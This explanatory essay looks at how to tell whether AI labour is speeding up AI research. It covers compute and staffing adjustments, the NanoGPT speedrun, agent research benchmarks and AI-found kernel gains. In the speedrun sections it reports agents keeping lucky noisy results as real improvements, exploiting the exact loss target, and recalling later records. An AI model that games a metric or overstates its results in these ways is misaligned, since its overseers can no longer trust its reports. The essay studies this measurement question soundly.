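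Compute has grown faster than staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Compute can grow faster or slower than spending because prices change. A company that triples its spending gets about 4.3 times the compute if the rental price of chips falls 30%, but only 2.3 times if the price rises 30%. Rental prices jumped in early 2026, so the same spending that year could have bought quite different amounts of compute.

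Total compute also includes the chips that serve customers. The best estimate of how research and development compute is divided is again for OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 to final training runs and 90% to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. The second share is nine times the first, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used one third as much compute as training. The two figures may be based on different definitions of "training", but a gap that large shows how little outsiders know about the split. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models are closer to the 90% figure.

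AI labour adds a third use of research compute. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning AI systems that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst looking for automation has to count this compute separately from experiment compute. Otherwise, adjusting for experiment compute would also subtract the contribution of AI labour, which is the effect the analyst is trying to find.

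The spending shares needed for the weights are equally uncertain. According to a 2024 estimate also cited in the paper, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would make w roughly 0.33, but the estimate predates the recent growth in research budgets.

### A worked adjustment

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a company's research labour grows 1.5x a year and its experiment compute 3x, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Research input then grows about 2.05x a year:

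ln g_I = 0.55 · ln 1.5 + 0.45 · ln 3 ≈ 0.72

If efficiency has been growing 3x a year, then

r = ln 3 / 0.72 ≈ 1.5

Now the growth of experiment compute rises from 3x to 5x a year, while labour grows as before and AI gives no help. Input growth rises to about 2.6x a year:

ln g_I = 0.55 · ln 1.5 + 0.45 · ln 5 ≈ 0.95

Multiplying by r gives an ln g_A of about 1.45, so efficiency growth settles at roughly 4.3x a year. The acceleration factor is 1.45 / 1.10, or 1.3. If efficiency growth at this company rose from 3x to 4.3x a year, an analyst would have no reason to credit AI.

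The result depends on the weights, which also change the estimate of r.

| Weight of labour | Input growth before | r | Efficiency growth after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 2.7 | 3x | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.7x | 2.0 | 3.7x | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 2.05x | 1.5 | 4.3x | 1.3 |
| 0.33 | 2.4x | 1.3 | 4.6x | 1.4 |
| 0 | 3x | 1.0 | 5x | 1.5 |

Even in the bottom row, which corresponds to the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute growth of 5x a year explains an acceleration factor of only about 1.5. With the weights of the main example, compute would have to grow almost 15x a year to explain a factor of 2 by itself. A surge in hiring could also explain part of an acceleration. If labour growth rose from 1.5x to 3.6x a year while compute growth rose to 5x, efficiency growth would double on the log scale without any automation.

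Suppose efficiency growth rose from 3x to 9x a year, an acceleration factor of 2, while human labour still grew 1.5x and experiment compute 5x. By the same arithmetic, AI tools would have to multiply researchers' effective output by a further 2.4 every year to account for the faster growth.

This adjustment is more complicated if the elasticity of substitution, σ, isn't 1, because the weights then change over time. With compute growing 5x a year and labour 1.5x, a σ of 0.5 would cut the weight of compute from 0.45 to about 0.20 within a year, as labour became more of a bottleneck. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, the weight would rise to about 0.63. The result changes even more if only near-frontier experiments matter. A company whose training runs grow as fast as its experiment compute can run no more of these experiments than before, so the extra chips would not speed up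 research at all. Something else would then have to explain the whole rise to 4.3x, and AI would be an obvious candidate.

The timing is uncertain too. When compute growth speeds up, efficiency growth rises gradually, because the faster growth takes time to build up into a larger stock of chips. In Jones's equation, once the remaining gap to the new rate is small, it halves in about ln 2 / (β · ln g_A) years. In the example, this takes about six months with Erdil and colleagues' median β for computer vision (0.985), and about two years with the low end of their 90% interval (0.224). Whitfill and colleagues also expect a half-life of months, but if two years is right, a burst of chip purchases in 2024 could still be raising efficiency growth in 2026, when AI tools had become much more useful.

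### How scale-dependent innovations inflate r

The calculation so far attributes all measured efficiency growth to new research. If some of that growth comes from older, scale-dependent innovations, the numerator of r is too large.

In Davidson's invented example of one company, research input grows 2.05x. The ordinary efficiency gain of 3.3x would then give an r of 1.7, and the same-compute gain of 2.5x would give an r of 1.3. Davidson argues for using the lower kind of figure to estimate how software would improve with a fixed stock of hardware, because developers could no longer count on larger training runs to make each new algorithm more valuable.

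The bias may be smaller if developers can choose what kind of algorithms to look for. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the possibility that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute were fixed, they might look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Historical data can't settle this, because the leading companies have never worked for long with fixed compute.

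To adjust a series from a period when training compute is growing, an analyst can give larger runs a term of their own:

ln g_A = r · ln g_I + s · ln g_T

Here g_T is the yearly growth factor of training compute, and s is the strength of scale dependence. Suppose training compute in the worked example also grows 3x a year at first and then 5x, and that a fifth of the initial efficiency growth, in logarithms, comes from larger runs. The estimate of r then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, while the predicted acceleration factor rises only from 1.32 to 1.35. Scale dependence therefore greatly affects forecasts that rely on r, but it matters much less for judging whether a trend break has an ordinary explanation, as long as training and experiment compute speed up together.

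### What an adjusted series would need

The part of efficiency growth that AI might explain is whatever remains after subtracting the other contributions:

remainder = ln g_A − r · [w · ln g_L + (1 − w) · ln g_E] − s · ln g_T

A company would need several kinds of data to calculate this every quarter:

- efficiency at fixed compute and with fixed training data
- the number of researchers and engineers, split by role and seniority and kept apart from sales and support staff
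- experiment compute, kept apart from final training runs, customer use and the chips that run AI workers
- spending on each input, to set the weights and show whether they are changing

The adjustment would also need a value of r from a period when AI gave little help, because AI's contribution would otherwise inflate the baseline. Whitfill and Wu consider it safe to ignore AI labour up to 2023 but borderline in 2024. The baseline would therefore have to come from years when the companies were much smaller and relied less on reinforcement learning, and r may have changed since then.

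Even perfect records might not be enough to separate the effects of staff and compute. When staff, compute and efficiency all grow at steady exponential rates, many combinations of weights fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with US productivity from 1948 to 2014. Research input and productivity moved together so closely that 67 years of data held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data couldn't even rule out that research input had no effect. An AI company could avoid this by deliberately varying staff and compute between teams, as in the proposed experiments.

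Outsiders lack nearly every item on the list. Even total compute is hard to establish for some companies because, as Epoch AI notes, Google and Meta don't allocate all of their chips to their frontier AI labs. There are no public figures for what companies spend on AI labour in research. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is in a share of research compute, but the company didn't give the starting share, so the increase could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

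Subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in total research spending gives the growth in research input, without counting chips or people. But this requires a price index for AI research, and no existing index fits, because wages and chip prices move so differently.

Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track researcher headcount, how compute is distributed across uses, and how research spending is split between capital and labour. They suggest that companies could report the last two to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a trend break that began at only one company.

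## The NanoGPT speed contest as a small test case

AI companies publish little of the data needed to separate the effect of AI labour from that of more staff and chips. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, avoids part of this problem at a tiny scale. Contestants use the same hardware and training text to reach the same target, and every record comes with its code, date and contributors' names. If AI help speeds up the search for better training methods, record times should start falling faster.

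### The rules and the record times

Keller Jordan founded the contest in 2024, building on small training programs by Andrej Karpathy. Contestants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The model can use about 124 million parameters per token, the same number as the smallest GPT-2. Contestants can change the network design, the optimizer and the code that runs on the chips.

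Karpathy's program took 45 minutes in May 2024. By the start of 2025 the record was about 214 seconds, and by March 2026 it was under 86. On October 28, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) announced a cut from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg's method gives the network hints retrieved from n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens). On a log scale, this step is larger than all the progress between the start of 2025 and his entry.

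Machines differ slightly in speed, so a contestant first reruns the previous record on their own machine. The official time then falls by the difference between that rerun and the contestant's new run. For example, one contestant reran an 86.10-second record in 86.74 seconds and got 86.22 with the new changes, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58.

The series still isn't perfectly consistent. In Brunborg's list of records, one entry rises from 176 to 180.8 seconds because of a new timing method and a newer software version. That 2.7% increase is larger than most of the gains AI systems later contributed.

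### Old ideas and new ones

In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to classify the 77 records up to that point by how original each idea was and where it came from. Together, the records had made training about 31 times as fast.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, fast code for comparing tokens | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcuts between layers, based on an image network | 3.0x |
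| Invented in the contest | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.6x |

The three factors multiply, so imported ideas account for more than half of the gain on a log scale. Many of these ideas were easy to use. One contestant gained about 30% mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. METR rated most such changes shallow or moderate, and the two groups together produced about 21x of the 31x gain.

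Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The steep early slope therefore mostly reflects how quickly contestants could apply existing research. The pace dropped sharply once they had used up the existing ideas that were easy to apply, though research elsewhere may not have slowed.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, sorted the records by the type of change instead. He had Claude pick one category for each, such as architecture or optimizer, and spot-checked the answers. Architecture contributed the most. This category covers fairly modest design changes, like different activation functions or extra connections between layers, and nothing as radical as replacing the transformer. The shares are rough because many records combine several changes.

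### Seconds and operations

Training time can fall without a reduction in training compute. In July 2025, a contestant cut the record from 178 to 173.8 seconds by upgrading PyTorch. Lower-precision arithmetic, or code that keeps the chips busier, can also shorten training this way.

Over a longer period, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on whether the unit is training time or number of operations. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR review, cites an estimate that the time needed to train a GPT-2-level model fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year. Gundlach estimates that the number of operations fell only about 30-fold, or 1.6x a year. On a log scale, the first rate is about twice the second.

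Most of this gap opened before the contest. Karpathy's 2024 program already made good use of the chips, and Gundlach finds that improvements other than reducing the number of operations contributed only about 1.1x from then until 2026. His operation counts and categories both come from AI tools, so the figure is approximate. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* suggests a larger role for engineering. By its rough estimates, engineering changes accounted for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved during part of 2025. The two analyses divide progress slightly differently, since some engineering changes also avoid unnecessary operations.

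Gundlach also warned that loading data and preparing code would matter more as times got shorter, and recommended measuring operations and training text instead of time. His warning applies even more at 6.7 seconds, where saving one second of overhead would count as a gain of about 15%, compared with about 0.04% at 45 minutes.

The contest achieved a 31-fold speed-up in under two years, but Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 because contestants were using research from that whole period. This gives a rate of 1.6x a year, almost identical to the 1.58x that he and his colleagues at MIT found for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He calls the match "suspiciously close". The two sources agree less well over the years they share, 2019 to 2023, when the MIT experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x and the contest rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suspects that tricks specific to the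 contest explain part of the difference, but also thinks his team probably missed some innovations.

### Whether AI-credited records bent the slope

By April 2026, the official history credited each of four records jointly to an AI system and a person. All four systems were built specifically for research or optimization. Hiverge improved how the chips share work, Locus sped up the loss calculation, and Aster reduced wasted memory access. Station changed the training schedule and also found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

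METR rated none of these contributions as deep, but they weren't clearly worse than recent human records. With only four examples, it couldn't tell whether AI systems tend to find shallower improvements. It also didn't know how much people had guided the systems or how many attempts had failed.

*Aster* (2026) reports small gains of 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster, which took the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes a larger step in June 2026, when an automated system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Measured in logarithms, these four steps make up only about 9% of the progress from just before Hiverge's record to Recursive's, so the slope would have been almost the same without them.

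The table gives the pace in different periods, calculated from the record times. These times measure training speed, which isn't quite the same as algorithmic efficiency.

| Period | Record time | Increase in speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to start of 2025 | 2,700 s to 214 s | About 70x |
| Start of 2025 to mid-July 2025 | 214 s to 174 s | 1.5x |
| Mid-July 2025 to March 2026 | 174 s to 85.6 s | 2.8x |
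| March to October 2026, before Brunborg | 85.6 s to 39.9 s | 3.5x |
| March to October 2026, with Brunborg | 85.6 s to 6.7 s | About 65x |

Progress sped up in the second half of 2025, and several records came before Hiverge's, so the AI-credited entries can't have started the faster pace. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* counted five AI-credited records and found no clear change in slope. It also noted that contestants may have used AI without saying so, which could explain some of the progress since late 2025. The credits identify who submitted a record but not whether a person or an AI came up with the idea.

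That review came out before the large drops of autumn 2026. The acceleration factor for March to October, relative to the previous eight months, is about 1.2 without Brunborg's record and about 4 with it. The second figure depends on a single innovation, which may be a one-time jump. The next several records will be more informative than Brunborg's, especially if they don't depend on n-gram hints.

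### What people and agents achieve for the same money

An AI system can improve on a record and still be a poor researcher if a person could have made more progress with less money. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than people at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

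If G(x) is the percentage gain an agent finds with x dollars, and each 1% costs c dollars in human labour, the horizon x* satisfies

G(x*) = x* / c

The definition assumes that the agent runs out of ideas faster than people do. If the agent never fell behind, there would be no such budget.

To estimate c, METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for those six records, so METR scaled them up. This gave about 16 hours per 1% gain, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

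People's memories and an AI's reading of code are weak evidence of how many hours people worked. The figure also leaves out the work behind ideas that contestants took from published papers. METR tested $1,000 and $10,000 as alternatives.

Each 1% gain took roughly the same effort as the record fell from three minutes to about one and a half. In Jones's equation, this means β was close to zero, so ideas weren't getting noticeably harder to find. That makes the contest unusually sensitive to AI help, because with β at zero, even a one-time increase in researchers' output would make the trend permanently steeper. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range.

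So little human work goes into the contest that its rate of progress could also change sharply without AI. METR estimates the total human effort from May 2024 to April 2026 at only 1,650 hours, less than a year of full-time work for one person. One determined newcomer could double the pace. Doubling it at a company with hundreds of researchers would take a much larger change.

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. METR chose such a late record because in earlier trials from record 12, some models recognised the situation and applied improvements they remembered from later records.

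GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs many times. The agents had been keeping lucky results, which appears to be a common problem. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight other agent runs on the contest. Only 16% of the results that agents took for improvements really beat the best so far in that run, yet agents built on 91% of these supposed improvements in later experiments.

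The two newest models found real improvements.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after re-validation | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Expenditure horizon at $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon at $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon at $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the gain the maintainer would accept | About 60% | About 50% |

At METR's central rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of about 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of their cost in most runs, while the human figure includes only labour. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. A more frugal setup would have cut the agents' costs, but METR thinks it wouldn't have changed the horizons dramatically or raised the largest gain, because progress slowed so much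 as spending rose.

The contest's maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training text reaches the chips, which the model found by timing each step. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some exploited the exact target, for example by stopping training at the first check where the loss reached 3.28.

### Longer runs with newer models

Agents have improved quickly at this kind of task. Josifoski, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for earlier records and asked them to reproduce the next improvement, and the agents often struggled. In later runs, agents had to find improvements on their own, mostly in a separate track of the contest where only the optimizer, its settings and the starting values of the parameters can change. That track is scored by the number of training steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28.

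Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on this track. They ran about 10,000 experiments, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But both agents could read the improvements people were posting, and their best results combined and tuned those ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

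In August 2026, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. Agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result by then was 2,600. Each score below is the share of that gap a model closed in its best run.

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
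| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

In Prime Intellect's test, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the model with the longest horizon in METR's experiment. METR's figures therefore probably understate what current agents can do, but it is unclear by how much, because the two tests had different starting points. METR's agents started from the record itself, after people and AI systems had already found the easier gains, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the record, where known techniques still helped. The comparison between models is also noisy because most had only a few runs, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising ones, for up to 8.7 days in Fable 5's case.

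All the models found similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that no longer helped. None invented a fundamentally new method. Skill at experimenting could still speed up a company's research, since much of that research also consists of testing and combining known ideas.

A test closer to METR's gave much weaker results. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, built by Intology, the company behind Locus. The benchmark gives agents about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips without internet access. The agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

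### From the contest to frontier research

Some contest ideas work in far larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, used Muon or a version of it. Gundlach also finds gains at 1.5 billion parameters that are only slightly smaller than those at 124 million. Jordan has pointed out that other tricks probably won't transfer, because they depend on settings that suit one particular model. N-gram hints may not transfer either, since a large model can learn common short sequences without them.

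None of the contest's innovations clearly shows the strong scale dependence that Gundlach's team found for the transformer. Because the model size is fixed, contestants have little reason to look for methods that help only in huge training runs. A trend break in the record times could therefore mean that AI has become good at tuning small models, while the discoveries that matter most at the frontier come no faster than before.

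Experiments in the contest also need little compute. One contestant METR interviewed said that a shortage of ideas, rather than compute, had slowed progress. AI labour should help more here than at a company where researchers wait for chips. But METR compared people working alone with agents working alone, and most research at AI companies now involves both. A person who chooses the direction and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either, but METR's experiment can't measure this.

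Developers may also train models on the contest. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to propose changes to the contest's training code, with rewards based on how fast the model reached a loss of 3.28. OpenAI tests its models on a version of the contest, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it also trains models on the contest. A model trained this way could set records in the contest without being equally useful on research problems it has never seen.

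## AI-found improvements and whether they show in the totals

AI systems have also found improvements to the software that companies use to train and run their largest models. Some of these improvements are now in use. Whether they change the efficiency trend depends on how many there are and how large they are.

### Converting gains into days of progress

Reported gains come in many forms, such as a faster piece of code or a lower bill. One way to compare them is to ask how long the field would normally take to make the same gain. If an improvement multiplies efficiency by m, and efficiency normally grows by a factor of g a year, the gain is worth

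days of progress = 365 · ln m / ln g

A 1% cut in training time multiplies algorithmic efficiency by about 1.01. That equals 3.3 days of progress if efficiency grows 3x a year, or 1.6 days if it grows 10x a year, as Epoch AI guesses.

Growth of 3x a year equals about 109 successive gains of this size. To double the rate, AI systems would have to find 109 a year on top of what people find, or about one every three days. To cause a trend break, they would have to do this every year.

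Even this calculation tends to overstate AI's contribution. It assumes that the gains multiply in full, although separately measured gains often overlap. It also assumes that nobody else would have found them. If an AI system finds an improvement in March that engineers would have found in September, the company benefits from the AI's discovery only for those six months.

### AlphaEvolve and the 1% cut in Gemini's training time

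AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions go into the prompts for the next round.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) had the system search for a better rule for choosing the tile size than the one Google's engineers had designed. They collected matrix shapes from real use and kept half of them for the final test.

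The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put it into production. The gain shrank because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a component takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − p + p/s

The kernel became 1.23 times as fast and total training time fell by 1%, so by Amdahl's law the kernel originally took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%, equivalent to two and a half weeks of progress.

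According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), another rule from the system had been assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres for over a year. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. If extra capacity counts the same as extra efficiency, this is worth 2.3 days of progress. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues note that tools used later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the discovery, though real, may have added nothing to the total.

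Google has not published a larger figure for Gemini since. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for chip design but gives no new training saving, and Google Cloud was still advertising the original 1% and 0.7% in July 2026. The same update includes a much larger gain at the financial company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Taken at face value, that doubling is worth 230 days. Google doesn't describe Klarna's starting code, but that code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

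AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues write that optimizing a kernel took several months before AlphaEvolve and takes days with it, though in the announcement the earlier figure is weeks. A saving of either size could speed up later research, but it is an input to research, not a gain in training efficiency.

### TTT-Discover and the kernel contests

AlphaEvolve changes the prompts but leaves the language model as it is. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead kept training the model on the one problem they wanted to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, rewards the best single solution, even if most attempts are poor. A run with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b makes about 25,600 attempts and costs around $500.

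TTT-Discover was tested on past contests run by GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers. One contest was to speed up TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold. On four types of chip, its kernels ran between 1.14 and 2.06 times as fast as the best human entries. In another contest, on a kernel that DeepSeek uses to run its models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

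The contest organizers reviewed the TriMul kernel and found its strategy similar to the best human one but better executed. The kernel merges more steps, which reduces the time spent moving data in and out of memory. They also warned that it stores intermediate values at low precision. The contest rules allow this, but it could make the calculation unstable in a full workload.

Language models don't use TriMul, so this record adds nothing to their training efficiency. If TTT-Discover achieved the same speed-ups on a kernel that takes up 5% of a language model's training time, its 2.06x result would equal about nine days of progress, and its 1.18x result on Nvidia's H100 chip would equal about two and a half days.

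Small gains of this kind are also hard to compare. The published H100 time for the TriMul kernel is 1,161 microseconds, but *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) gives 1,262 for the same code with a different compiler version. A later version reduced the time to 1,164 without any change to the kernel. In October 2026, a newer AI-found kernel ran in 1,129 microseconds. This is a 12% improvement on the earlier kernel with the same compiler version, but only 3% on the published time.

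### The 52-fold speed-up at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

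In the common unit, a 52x speed-up would equal 3.6 years of progress. Anthropic did not save anything like that much on its own training runs, and according to a footnote, the result should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Without reducing the number of operations, code that uses 1% of a chip's capacity can become at most 100 times faster, and code that uses half can become at most twice as fast.

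The comparison between models is more useful, because they all start from the same code. It shows fast improvement at optimization tasks with a clear goal and a quick test. The human estimate stops at eight hours, so the comparison doesn't show how far people would get with more time.

In a second experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent about a week on it. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

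### GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's running costs

OpenAI has reported the largest gains on code that a leading developer already had in production. According to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that run the company's models, and this and the model's other kernel work together cut the cost of serving users by 20%.

Sol also improved its own draft model, a smaller model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments, supervised the training and dealt with hardware failures. The new draft model increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

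A 20% cut in cost means 1.25 times as much output for the same money. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices that running costs fall by a factor of about 3 each year, so a cut of this size is worth about 74 days of progress. Five such cuts a year, on top of existing progress, would double the pace, making running costs fall about 9x a year. It would take 109 gains of the size that AlphaEvolve made in training to have the same effect.

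But OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to achieve the 20%, how much its engineers would normally have saved in that time, or whether the two gains overlap. Making answers cheaper to generate can help training only indirectly, for example by speeding up reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate a lot of text.

| Improvement | Baseline | Reported gain | Days of progress at 3x a year | In use? |
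|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Engineers' production rule | 1% less training time | 3.3 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, job scheduling | Google's production rule | 0.7% of capacity recovered | 2.3 | Yes |
| TTT-Discover, TriMul on H100 | Best human contest entry | 1.18x on one kernel | 0 for language models | No known use in their training |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's test | Supplied starting code | 52x | No meaningful conversion | No, a test |
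| GPT-5.6 Sol, kernels | OpenAI's production code | 20% lower serving cost | 74, for running costs | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, draft model | OpenAI's earlier draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | At least 46, for running costs | Yes |

### Savings that operation counts miss

A strict measure of algorithmic efficiency excludes even AlphaEvolve's 3.3 days. The new tiling rule organizes the same multiplications differently, so Gemini's training takes less time but the same number of operations. The same is true of better job scheduling.

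Whether these savings show up in outside estimates depends on how analysts calculate training compute. Some use the approximation 6ND, which depends only on the size of the model and its training text, so a faster kernel doesn't change the result. Others multiply the number of chips by the training time and an assumed utilization rate. If a faster kernel shortens the run and they don't adjust that rate, they will underestimate the compute and mistake better chip use for a better algorithm.

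Faster kernels can still strengthen the feedback loop by letting the same chips run more experiments. A company that counts experiment compute in operations would subtract this part of AI's contribution too, as it would if it counted the chips that run AI workers.

But gains from better chip use can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a training run uses 40% of its chips' theoretical capacity. Perfect use would make it 2.5 times as fast, a one-time gain equal to about ten months of progress at 3x a year. New chips may create more room for improvement, but a lasting trend break in training efficiency requires methods that use fewer operations. The figures that Google and OpenAI have published for their own models don't measure gains from such methods.

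### Which results reach the public

METR (2026), in its work on expenditure horizons, cautions that reports of AI contributions are biased toward successes. A company that announces a faster kernel rarely lists the kernels its system failed to improve. Google DeepMind did report success rates for AlphaEvolve in mathematics, where the system beat the best known solution on about 20% of more than 50 problems and matched it on about 75%. The company gave no success rate for its attempts to improve training code.

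TTT-Discover is a partial exception, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues published results for every problem they tried. Besides the contest on DeepSeek's kernel, they fell short of an earlier AI result on one mathematical inequality and only tied the record for packing circles into a square, although *How much has discovery accelerated?* describes them as advancing the frontier on every problem.

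Selection can also exaggerate the size of a gain. If an AI system tests 100 useless changes and each timing has a typical error of 0.5%, the best one will appear to save about 1.25% on average, which is more than AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini. Agents in the NanoGPT experiments repeatedly made this mistake. Google's results are more reliable here because its engineers tested the tiling rule on shapes that AlphaEvolve had not optimized for and measured the scheduling rule again after putting it into use.

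In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a clarification from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the training setup already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted it and run the job. Liu called this "a huge deal", but he estimated that it saved two researchers perhaps two weeks each, or about a month of labour in total, and Sol did not develop a new training method.

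Secrecy creates a bias in the other direction. A company gains little by publishing a method that would help its competitors, so the most valuable discoveries may be the least likely to become public.

### Whether discovery has sped up overall

Counting all the discoveries in a field, whoever made them, avoids part of the bias in success stories. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected such counts over time for *How much has discovery accelerated?* and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that some errors remain.

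Reports of software vulnerabilities rose most sharply. The table converts each partial count for 2026 to a yearly rate.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Marked as AI-found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8x | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11x | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8x | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5x | 26 |

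AI is a plausible cause, but the labels explain little of the rise for Firefox and Microsoft. The number of reports also exaggerates the change in serious risk. In one database, all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers exploited rose by 10%.

In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found a likely acceleration, but it was harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics preprints in a large public repository rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers need not mean more important results. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, but too few problems on those lists have been solved to establish a rate. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős seems to show a speed-up, but the dates of many solutions are unreliable.

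They found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series on algorithms.

| Series | What improves | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | Last accepted record cut the time by about 23% | That record |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a Wikipedia file | No record since October 2023 | None |
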